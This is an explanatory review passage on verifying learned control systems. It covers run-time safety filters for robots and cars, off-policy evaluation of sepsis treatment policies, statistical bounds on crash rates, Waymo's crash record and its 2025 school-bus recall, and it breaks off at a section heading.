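Even with accurate perception, a filter must identify which of the available actions is safe. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested this on simulated robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such policies often complete a task unsafely. On LIBERO-10, a standard set of tasks, the policy π0.5 succeeded in 88 per cent of runs, but only 70.5 per cent of runs were free of violations. Violations included pushing another object more than 5 mm, pressing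 with a force above 200 newtons and tilting a carried object too far.

Bolla's filter uses the simulator itself as its world model:

1. The policy proposes a movement half a second long.
2. The filter copies the exact state of the simulator and tries the movement in the copy. If it causes no violation, the robot carries out the first quarter of a second, and the policy proposes a new movement.
3. If the movement does cause a violation, the filter tries 15 other proposals from the same policy and picks the one with the fewest violations.
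4. If all 16 are unsafe, the filter also tries two fallbacks, lifting the arm about 2 cm or lifting it and moving it away from the nearest object. It uses one if that would cause fewer violations.

Because the predictions are exact, no other world model could do better with the same proposals and selection rule. Across three policies, the filter raised the share of safe runs by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered conditions. For π0.5 on LIBERO-10, the share rose from 70.5 to 94 per cent, although the filter replaced the policy's first proposal in only 4.9 per cent of decisions.

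A real robot has no exact copy of the world, so Bolla also trained networks, called critics, to predict violations. The usual score for such a predictor is the AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen dangerous case as more dangerous than a randomly chosen safe one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect critic scores 1.

The critics scored up to 0.864 over all decisions. When they compared the 16 movements available at a single moment, they scored only 0.551 to 0.560, barely better than guessing. One critic that received no information about the proposed movement also reached 0.864 over all decisions.

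The crossing shows how a critic can get both results. Suppose half the decisions are made close to an occupied crossing, where "stop" is safe but "go" and "slow" are dangerous, and the other half on an empty road, where all three actions are safe. A critic gives every action at the crossing a danger score of 0.9 and every action on the empty road 0.1. Three of every four safe actions are on the empty road and score lower than the dangerous ones, and the fourth is at the crossing and ties with them. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 3.5/4, or 0.875. But the critic cannot help the car choose at the crossing, because it gives all three actions there the same score.

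Such a critic may be useful as an alarm. But when the first movement was unsafe and a safe alternative existed, Bolla's best critic picked a safe one only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for a random choice. This doesn't prove that critics can't learn to choose, because only 1,641 of the 46,202 decisions in the training data offered both safe and unsafe movements, and all of them came from one policy.

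### How exact the positions must be

Choosing a safe alternative also requires more accurate positions than detecting danger does. Bolla added random errors to the object positions that the filter received. On LIBERO-Spatial, another set of tasks, the filter still recognised unsafe proposals well when the median error was 2.35 mm (AUROC 0.95). But the share of cases in which it then chose a safe alternative fell from 100 to 61 per cent.

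In complete runs, a median position error of 3.18 mm removed 70 per cent of the filter's safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34 per cent on LIBERO-10. The second figure is less certain, because its error range overlaps with that of the exact filter. Part of the loss came from the 5 mm limit on pushing objects. A position error can make an object seem to have moved too far already, and the filter then can't register a new violation. Without this effect, the losses were 39 per cent on LIBERO-Spatial and 21 per cent on LIBERO-10.

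The median error was also a poor guide to how much the errors reduced the safety gain. A network that read positions from images had a median error of only 0.56 mm for the objects the arm was supposed to leave alone, but a tenth of those errors were above 3.4 mm. The safety gain with this network was 6.5 points smaller than with random errors of about the same median.

Errors in the physics can matter as much as errors in position. On LIBERO-10, the filter's ability to choose fell more with a 10 per cent error in friction than with a median position error of 9.42 mm.

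### The role of fallbacks and the time available

In 43 per cent of the LIBERO-Spatial decisions where π0.5's first proposal was unsafe, none of 64 proposals was safe, so choosing among them could not have helped. Bolla therefore tested the filter's two parts, the fallbacks and the choice among the other proposals, separately. Removing the fallbacks lowered the share of safe runs by 5.8 percentage points on LIBERO-Spatial and 9.5 on LIBERO-10. Removing the choice among the other proposals while keeping the fallbacks lowered it by only 0.8 and 3.5 points, differences that could be due to chance.

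A good fallback therefore helped this policy more than a wide choice of actions did, so the critics' poor ranking is less of an obstacle than the paper's title suggests. However, the filter still had to compare the first proposal with the fallbacks accurately, and Bolla ran this version only with the exact simulator.

The filter was also too slow for real use on the computer Bolla used. The robot moves for only 0.25 s per decision, but the filter took 0.3 to 0.4 s to approve a safe movement and 5 to 8 s on average when the first proposal was unsafe, which is when a quick response matters most.

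### A braking rule around a learned policy

If the physics is simple enough, a formula can replace the simulator. Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, consider three vehicles in a line. The first makes an emergency stop, the last brakes as hard as it can after a short delay, and a learned policy controls the middle one. The middle vehicle hits the one in front if it brakes too gently and gets hit from behind if it brakes too hard. The vehicles share their positions, speeds and braking limits by radio.

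When the alert arrives, a program calculates the constant braking rate that would cause the least harm. Harm depends on the vehicles' masses and on the square of the speed difference at impact. The program then simulates what the policy would do, and uses the policy only if its predicted harm is no greater. The researchers tested this on 5,000 simulated emergencies with gaps of 5 to 10 m between vehicles:

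| Method | Runs with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant braking | 85.26% | 9.9 |
| Learned policy alone | 74.74% | 12.2 |
| Policy with the check | 59.9% | 7.4 |

The policy alone crashed less often than the rule, but its crashes were worse. The combination did better than either because the two often failed in different situations. The researchers deliberately used a partly trained policy, which left more errors for the check to catch. In a further test with trained policies, the combined system crashed in 59 to 60 per cent of runs and the rule in 85 per cent. The researchers report no results for the trained policies alone in that test, so it is unclear how much the check contributed.

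The check is described as provably safe, which is too strong a claim because the system crashed in most runs. The check ensures only that the predicted harm is no greater than with the best constant braking, and only if the radio data and the model of the vehicles are correct. In many of the runs, the vehicles probably started too close together for any braking to prevent a crash, so they were never in a permitted state.

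The study also shows that full braking can be a bad fallback. When the middle vehicle simply braked as hard as possible, 94 per cent of runs ended in a collision, and the average harm was 33.6.

### A blend with model predictive control

In *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control* (Tatari, 2026), the car averages the outputs of two controllers instead of choosing between them. A learned policy and model predictive control, which replans at every step, each propose a steering angle. The car then uses

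steering = 0.92 × policy + 0.08 × model predictive control

Tatari chose these weights using a score that rewarded accurate tracking and small steering movements. This score favoured the policy, which was the more accurate controller under normal conditions. In simulation at 15 m/s, the typical distance from the intended path was 1.7 cm for both the policy and the blend, and 2.8 cm for model predictive control.

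Tatari then ran each controller 125 times from a range of starting positions. The policy strayed more than 1 m from the path in three runs, all at the edge of the conditions it had trained on. Model predictive control failed in none, but the blend failed in the same three runs as the policy because the other controller has too little weight in the blend to correct it. The steering limit is 0.4 radians, so if the policy steers fully left and the other controller fully right, the car still steers 0.34 radians to the left.

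Tatari says the blend is not a full safety filter. It keeps the steering angle within the car's physical limit but has no test for rejecting the policy's command altogether. Tatari suggests reducing the policy's weight when sensors or messages from other vehicles indicate unfamiliar conditions, but has not tested this. Even equal weights might not be enough, because two opposite commands at the steering limit would cancel out and leave the wheels straight.

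### Conformal shielding

Both designs assume the vehicle knows its exact state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Its perception network outputs a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. Conformal prediction makes the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The filter allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

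The test used a simulated robot, in place of an aircraft, that follows the centre line of a taxiway with a camera. The robot has 15 possible states and three actions: left, right and straight on. If the set includes positions near both edges, turning left is unsafe in one position and turning right is unsafe in the other. If going straight on is also unsafe in one of the states, the robot has no safe action left.

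With 95 per cent sets, the robot completed more runs than with an ordinary filter, which trusts the network's single best estimate, and it was less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. With 99 and 99.5 per cent sets, it failed in these ways even less often, but it was very likely to get stuck and completed fewer runs than with the ordinary filter. Scarbro and colleagues count a stuck robot as the end of a run. A real robot would need a fallback, such as halting or taking another picture. Halting is much safer for an aircraft on a taxiway than for one in flight.

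These results come from probabilistic model checking that assumes errors are independent from step to step, so the results may be too favourable if the same taxiway marking causes the network to make errors on several images in a row.

The mathematical guarantee is weak, too. It applies only to perfect perception, and only if the robot never gets stuck. Under those conditions, the chance of failure within n steps is at most

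1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

where λ is the risk the filter tolerates for each action. At the strictest setting in the tests, λ was 0.1, so the limit for 30 steps is 96 per cent. Scarbro and colleagues leave a proof for imperfect perception to future work. They also collected the calibration images at random positions, while a robot with the filter will visit some positions more often than others, so the 95 per cent figure may not hold in use. They propose collecting new images with the filter running and recalibrating, but have not yet done so.

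### Waymo's validation layer and independence

Waymo's robotaxis also have a run-time check. In its August 2026 account of ten lessons from driving, Waymo describes a separate, AI-based system that checks every trajectory the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls this system an independent layer and a "hard backstop". It uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, among other techniques.

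A check can use AI and still be independent. A formula can test whether a car has room to stop, but judging whether someone at the kerb is about to step out requires a learned prediction. A learned check makes its own mistakes, though, as Bolla's critics did. *Physical AI* (2026) therefore calls for evidence that such a check gives accurate probabilities, covers the situations that will arise and responds in time.

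According to the same survey, a separate checker helps only if its failures are sufficiently independent of the policy's. Separate code is not enough, because two programs can fail together if they share a camera, a map, training data or a power supply. If Waymo's layer relies on the checking signals from Waymo's foundation model, or on the same list of objects as the driving software, it could approve a path through a pedestrian who is missing from the list.

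Waymo's cars have lidar and radar as well as cameras, so a check could look for any solid object in the car's path without using that list. As with the driver and the critic, the benefit would depend on how often the two fail together, as they might when a van hides the pedestrian from both the cameras and the lidar.

It is reasonable to call Waymo's validation layer separate, but how independent its failures are from the driving software's is unknown. Engineers could measure this in a simulator by deleting a pedestrian from the driving software's object list and counting how often the layer still rejected the trajectory. They could also count how often the layer had approved the trajectory in real incidents. Waymo reports neither figure in its two posts, nor how often the layer intervenes or what the car does when it rejects a trajectory.

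### The cost of needless interventions

A robot that avoids collisions by never moving is useless. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that left the motorway by the next exit after failing to find a safe gap in moderate traffic. Bolla's filter also lowered π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-10, from 88 to 83 per cent, but it raised the share of runs that were both safe and successful from 62 to 81.5 per cent, so the trade was worthwhile.

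How well a filter works depends largely on how much evidence it requires before it intervenes. Suppose the detector from the earlier examples, with 10 per cent misses and 5 per cent false reports, checks the crossing five times while the car can still stop, and its errors are independent.

| The filter stops the car if someone appears in | Pedestrians missed | Needless stops at empty crossings |
|---|---|---|
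| The last image | 10% | 5% |
| Any of the five images | 0.001% | 23% |
| At least two of the five images | 0.05% | 2.3% |

Requiring two reports cuts needless stops to a tenth of those under the "any image" rule, but the car misses about 46 times as many pedestrians. If something hides the pedestrian throughout 2 per cent of approaches, all three rules miss those pedestrians, and the difference between the last two rules hardly matters.

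Needless stops are also a safety problem, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can be hit from behind. *Towards Safe World Models* therefore recommends reporting a filter's false alarms, delays, task success and rate of successful recoveries together. A robotaxi needs a very low false-alarm rate. If it passes 200 empty crossings a day, even the 2.3 per cent rule would make it stop needlessly four or five times.

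## Estimating failure rates from records and from operation

Researchers use detailed hospital records of past treatments and outcomes to estimate how a new treatment policy would have performed, a method called off-policy evaluation. They can't try an untested policy on thousands of patients to measure its death rate, and simulators are less useful in medicine because no model of a sick person is as accurate as a model of a braking car. Robotaxis already drive on public roads, so researchers can count their crashes directly. In both cases, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of relevant events, which can be tiny even in a huge data set.

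### Off-policy evaluation

Suppose doctors gave a drug to 20 of 100 patients with the same condition. Fifteen of those 20 survived, as did 48 of the other 80. Researchers want to know how many of the 100 would have survived under a policy of giving everyone the drug.

One method uses importance weights, like those in the accelerated crash simulations, to correct for the difference between the doctors' choices and the policy's. The doctors gave the drug with probability 0.2 and the policy gives it with probability 1, so each treated patient counts 1/0.2 = 5 times and untreated patients don't count. The estimated survival rate is (5 × 15)/(5 × 20), or 75 per cent, compared with 63 per cent in the records.

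If treatment takes many steps, the weight is a product. *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics with Factored Action Spaces* (2025), which evaluates policies on hospital records, gives it as

w = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

where π is the probability that the new policy takes the recorded action in that state, and π_b is the probability that the doctors did. Researchers usually have to estimate π_b from the same records.

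A second method trains a network to predict the total reward if a patient in state s receives action a and the policy chooses every later action. For each recorded step, the training target is the recorded reward plus the network's discounted prediction for the next state and the action the policy would choose there. The method can use every record, even if the doctors later departed from the policy. But where doctors hardly ever took the policy's action, the network extrapolates from other patients, and the records contain almost nothing to check its prediction against.

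The doubly robust method uses the weights to correct the model. Suppose the model predicts that 70 per cent of patients would survive with the drug. That would be 14 of the 20 treated patients, but 15 survived. Each treated patient counts five times, so the correction is 5 × (15 − 14)/100, or 5 percentage points, and the estimate is again 75 per cent. With enough data, this method gives the right answer if either the model or the weights are right. It can fail if both are wrong, and very large weights make the correction erratic.

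### Twenty decisions in a row

Suppose a policy always picks one particular action at each step, and doctors pick that action half the time. The chance that a record matches the policy over 20 steps is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. A database of 45,000 patients would probably contain no such record. If the doctors agreed with the policy 90 per cent of the time, about 12 per cent of the records would match. Importance weights therefore work best for policies that differ little from current practice.

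One refinement weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) notes that this can make estimates for long treatments less variable. The refinement doesn't help if the only reward is survival at the end, because all the decisions come before that reward.

Researchers measure how much evidence remains by the effective sample size:

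ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size equals the number of patients if they all have the same weight, and is close to 1 if one patient has nearly all the weight. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), it was 1.0 out of 500 patients for one learned policy. A single patient had 99.98 per cent of the total weight, so a weighted estimate would have been little more than that patient's outcome. A policy that chose treatments at random also had an effective sample size of 1.0.

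A fitted model doesn't need matching records, but it still has to predict the outcomes of treatments that the doctors rarely gave. A low effective sample size is therefore a warning about the model as well, although it doesn't measure the model's error.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known policy of this kind is for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and they often disagree about the doses. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used the records of about 17,000 intensive-care admissions to train a policy that chooses both doses. They sorted patients into 750 groups with similar measurements, used the group as the state, and let the policy choose among 25 combinations of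 doses every four hours. The reward depended on whether the patient survived.

They estimated that the policy was better than the doctors. In a separate set of hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses the policy recommended. A good policy would produce this pattern, but so might one that recommended moderate doses, because doctors give extreme doses mainly to the sickest patients, who are more likely to die whatever the treatment.

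Critics soon questioned the result. Jeter and colleagues (2019) asked whether the AI Clinician learns optimal strategies, and examined the treatments it recommended for individual patients. Gottesman and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, warned that such estimates can rest on very few patients, and asked whether a policy has access to everything that influenced the doctors' decisions.

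In medicine, the patient state plays the role of a perception layer's output, and it affects the evaluation as well as the policy. In the hypothetical records below, the state includes low blood pressure but not how ill a patient looks at the bedside, and doctors gave a drug mainly to the patients who looked very ill.

| Patients | Died with the drug | Died without it |
|---|---|---|
| Very ill | 45 of 90 (50%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
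| Less ill | 1 of 10 (10%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Both groups together | 46 of 100 (46%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |

The drug reduces deaths by ten percentage points in each group. But without a record of how ill the patients were, confounding makes the drug seem to nearly double the death rate. All three evaluation methods would then rank a policy that withholds the drug above one that gives it. Data from more patients with the same information missing would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

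A more detailed state reduces this problem but leaves fewer comparable patients. The AI Clinician's 750 groups and 25 actions make 18,750 combinations, more than the number of admissions. The length of a time step involves a similar trade-off, which *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) examines. A patient's blood pressure can fall and recover within four hours, so a single four-hour step may mix the reason for a treatment with its effect. Two-hour steps separate them better but double the number of decisions on which the doctors and the policy must agree.

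### Evaluations in 2026 and the lack of trials

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) tested learned policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke, using a registry of 129,000 patients. For one policy, the effective sample size was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21 per cent; a common rule of thumb is at least 10 per cent. The largest weight was almost 10¹⁵.

The study capped the weights at 10 and compared the doubly robust estimate with the fitted model's estimate. They differed by 0.055, above the study's tolerance of 0.02. After the researchers adjusted the reward for confounding, the difference fell to 0.007. This agreement suggests the calculation is sound, but both estimates use the same records, so a fact the doctors knew but nobody recorded could bias them equally.

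Other researchers check the estimates differently. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) uses the effective sample size to find decisions for which there are too few comparable patients. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy for steroid doses on one database and evaluated it on another. Testing on a second database can reveal that a policy fits only one hospital's habits, but it can't remove confounding if doctors everywhere give sicker patients more of a drug.

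None of these studies treated patients with the learned policy. The review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* says that policies like the AI Clinician need prospective evaluation, on new patients, before deployment, and that most clinical prediction models also lack such evidence. The strongest evidence in another review, *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, is for TREWS, a sepsis alarm that does not choose treatments. Across more than 590,000 patient encounters, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when doctors acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't. The quick responses were not assigned at random, so better-staffed wards could account for part of the difference.

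A randomised trial avoids confounding because it assigns treatment by chance rather than by a doctor's judgement. But a trial needs about 8,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 30 to 28 per cent. Off-policy evaluation can help researchers choose which policy to test in a trial, but the evidence so far is too weak to replace one.

### The rule of three

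Counting events in operation avoids the problem of matching records, because the system's own actions produce the outcomes. The difficulty is that the worst events are rare. If an event has a small probability p in each mile, and miles are independent, the chance of no events in n miles is about e^(−pn). This chance is 5 per cent when pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. If a car has driven n miles without the event, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate is therefore

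p ≤ 3/n

This is the rule of three. For the delivery drone that completed all 20 of its flights, it gives an upper bound of 15 per cent on the failure rate, close to the exact bound of 14 per cent.

According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the US road death rate was 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022 and has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below 1.34, a fleet would have to drive 224 million miles without a death. For a rate of 1.1, it would need 273 million.

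Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation published the best-known version of this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and arriving at 275 million miles. They also calculated how far a fleet with that death rate would have to drive to measure the rate to within 20 per cent. The relative uncertainty of a count of N events is about 1.96/√N, so the fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Waymo added about 100 million driverless miles to its published record in the first half of 2026. At that pace, driving 8.8 billion miles would take 44 years.

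### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares their crashes with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The ranges are 95 per cent intervals calculated from those counts, treating the human rate as exact.

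| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

These figures use the same methods as the latest peer-reviewed study of Waymo's crashes by type, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. It found that Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers, with an interval of 87 to 99 per cent. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the study's 11 crash types.

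Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explained that a fleet needs fewer miles to reach significance when events are frequent or differences are large. Waymo's record therefore provides stronger evidence about injuries, which are more frequent, than about deaths.

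In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. They identified 736 separate crashes on public roads in 1,692 federal crash records from 2021 to 2024. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below the human rate, with an interval of 60 to 75 per cent. The judgements were subjective, but the researchers included crashes they were unsure about, which raised Waymo's rate.

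None of the crashes was fatal, but this is weak evidence. In the same areas, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would include 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with a 33 per cent chance of none. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, almost three times the human rate.

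### How the human benchmark affects the result

Waymo calculates its human benchmark in four steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and total mileage from public records for the areas where it operates.
2. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
3. It raises the injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

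It also counts vehicles in crashes instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A fleet's rate is comparable only with the per-driver rate.

These choices strongly affect the estimated human crash rate. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculate a human rate of 1.27. The third step accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from the fourth step and from differences in the area covered, because central San Francisco is more dangerous than its suburbs.

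Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 per million miles is only 55 per cent lower than the overall human rate of 1.49 from Teoh and colleagues. That comparison understates the reduction, since Waymo's figure includes injuries too minor for most people to report and its cars drive on busier streets. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in these areas is strong, but the size of the difference is much less certain than the intervals in the table suggest.

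### Criticisms and replies

Many of Waymo's cars are empty when they crash, so fewer people are at risk. Teoh and colleagues found no occupants in 31 of the 64 cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless crashes from several companies with human ones. Someone was injured in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes and 66 per cent of the human ones. The driverless figure rose to 44 per cent when only occupied cars were counted, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap.

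Waymo replies that its figures also include injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by as much as injury crashes did, which is good evidence that empty cars account for only a small part of the reduction.

Streetsblog (2026) objects that human driving is far too low a bar because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues agree that a crash rate below this average does not make a car safe. Waymo says it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both points are reasonable, but measuring that effect doesn't settle how safe a robotaxi should be.

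*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than all human drivers and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent cars. These results contradict critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), who say that comparing Waymo with the human average, which includes old cars, mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Automatic braking mainly prevents a car from hitting the one in front, but almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo avoided were at intersections.

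Philip Koopman told Infobae that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. Infobae counted 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal records. Many of these may have been trivial, since Waymo estimates that 41 per cent of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, but that estimate does not address Koopman's point about unusual failures.

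The comparison also depends on data that other companies don't provide. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system for collecting data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors.

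### Rare situations within a good average

A car can have a low overall crash rate and still be dangerous in a rare situation. Suppose it meets a certain situation once in a million miles and injures someone in 10 per cent of cases, while human drivers do so in 0.1 per cent. In 271 million miles, the car would cause about 27 injury crashes in that situation, and human drivers would cause fewer than one. Waymo's 183 injury crashes could include all 27, and its overall rate would still be 82 per cent below the human one. Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses while their average record was excellent.

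Dividing the crashes by type helps, but the numbers soon become small. Teoh and colleagues found three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one. The interval for that ratio ran from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could have been much lower or higher than the human rate. Waymo's larger data set has 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected, which is enough to show a lower rate for cyclists in general but not for those who ride against traffic at night.

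To show that a car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with a particular situation, a tester needs to observe 3,000 encounters without a failure. If the situation occurs once in a million miles, that takes 3 billion miles of driving. The tester can create 3,000 encounters on a track or in a simulator much sooner, but then the result depends on how realistic they are.

Average figures also apply only to the conditions in which the fleet drove. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo's own comparison excludes freeways, and none of its cities gets much snow.

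### Pooling miles across software versions

The 271 million miles came from many versions of Waymo's software, and the company continually retrains its models on new driving data. Waymo says it combines the miles because smaller groups would produce less certain results, and because safety researchers routinely combine different versions of a technology, such as emergency brakes from several manufacturers. It also says it uses a separate process to decide whether each new version is safe to release.

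Pooling is appropriate for estimating what effect Waymo's service has had so far. It needs a further argument when someone uses the result to predict how the next version will behave. Suppose a fleet has driven 260 million miles on old versions and 10 million on a new one, all without a death. The rule of three then gives very different bounds:

| Miles counted | Upper bound on deaths per 100 million miles |
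|---|---|
| All miles, old and new | 1.1 |
| New miles, plus a tenth of the old ones | 8.3 |
| New miles only | 30 |

The first bound assumes that the new version is no more dangerous than the old ones, while the last excludes the old versions' data. The middle bound is a compromise that counts an old mile as a tenth of a new one. To justify that weight, engineers need evidence beyond the mileage, such as a list of what changed and the results of running the old and new versions through the same scenarios.

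A stable crash rate over time is some evidence for pooling. Subtracting Waymo's December 2025 figures from its June 2026 figures gives a rough estimate for the latest 100 million miles, though these include some Atlanta miles from 2025 that the earlier total left out. The estimate is 0.61 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.71 before, and 0.32 airbag crashes per million miles, compared with 0.28. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

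The number of Waymo crashes with serious injuries stayed at three over another 100 million miles, in which human drivers would have had about 20. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate over those miles is 3 such crashes per 100 million miles. The count may rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report.

Even so, a stable average over six months could hide one bad version. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week. If a version ran on every car for two weeks, the expected number of injury crashes would be about five at the usual rate, and eight if the version were 50 per cent more dangerous. But even at the usual rate, eight or more would occur by chance in about one such period in six. A serious injury, the outcome that matters most, would occur in only about one such period in eleven at the usual rate, so most versions would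 be replaced before one occurred.

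## Changing one layer after release

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses more often. US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo traced many of the incidents to a software release that had changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users.

Waymo explained the fault in a filing to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. According to Waymo, this feature caused no problems at school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025, which the company installed widely in mid-September.

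### From the prediction to the action

The filing describes a chain of events that runs through several layers:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. The new prediction method estimated what the bus or another priority vehicle intended to do.
3. From this estimate, the system calculated that the car might be in that vehicle's way.
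4. The system gave clearing the way priority over staying still for the bus, and the car drove on.

The car was already yielding, so it had presumably recognised the bus and its signals. A test of the detector alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

The first case Waymo knows of happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued past the stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on the same date, possibly the same one. In that incident, a driverless car came out of a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, close to students getting off.

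The new prediction method may still have been better than the old one on average. Suppose a new predictor lowers the share of wrong predictions from 6 to 4 per cent across all road users, but raises it from 1 to 10 per cent for stopped school buses. If one prediction in 1,000 concerns a stopped school bus, that tenfold increase adds only 0.009 percentage points to the overall error rate.

### The repair

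Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. After validating the fix, Waymo installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It then filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

A change to the predictor had exposed the fault, but the repair Waymo describes was to the car's priorities. The car no longer prioritises getting out of another vehicle's way over staying still for a school bus. This repair is sensible because it works even if the prediction is wrong, but it blocks only one of the ways a car can end up passing a bus. The update also changed other aspects of the cars' behaviour around school buses, so nobody outside Waymo can tell how much each change helped.

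Some incidents probably had other causes. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that the city's schools had recorded six cases since May 2025. Any in May came before the August release. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. Every affected car had the fix by then.

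School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes the Austin district's attempt to help, a four-hour session in early December in which Waymo tested two cars with seven of the district's buses. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. A short test can easily miss this kind of fault. Even if the cars had made 100 approaches without a mistake, the rule of three would put the upper bound on their failure rate at 3 per cent.

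The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary account of the January violation in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped for the bus and sent a query to Waymo's remote assistance staff about whether it was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. From the street, this looked like the failures of the previous autumn, but here the car went ahead after a person's mistake. The query also suggests that the car's perception layer had not settled whether this was a school bus with active signals.

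### The regulator's query

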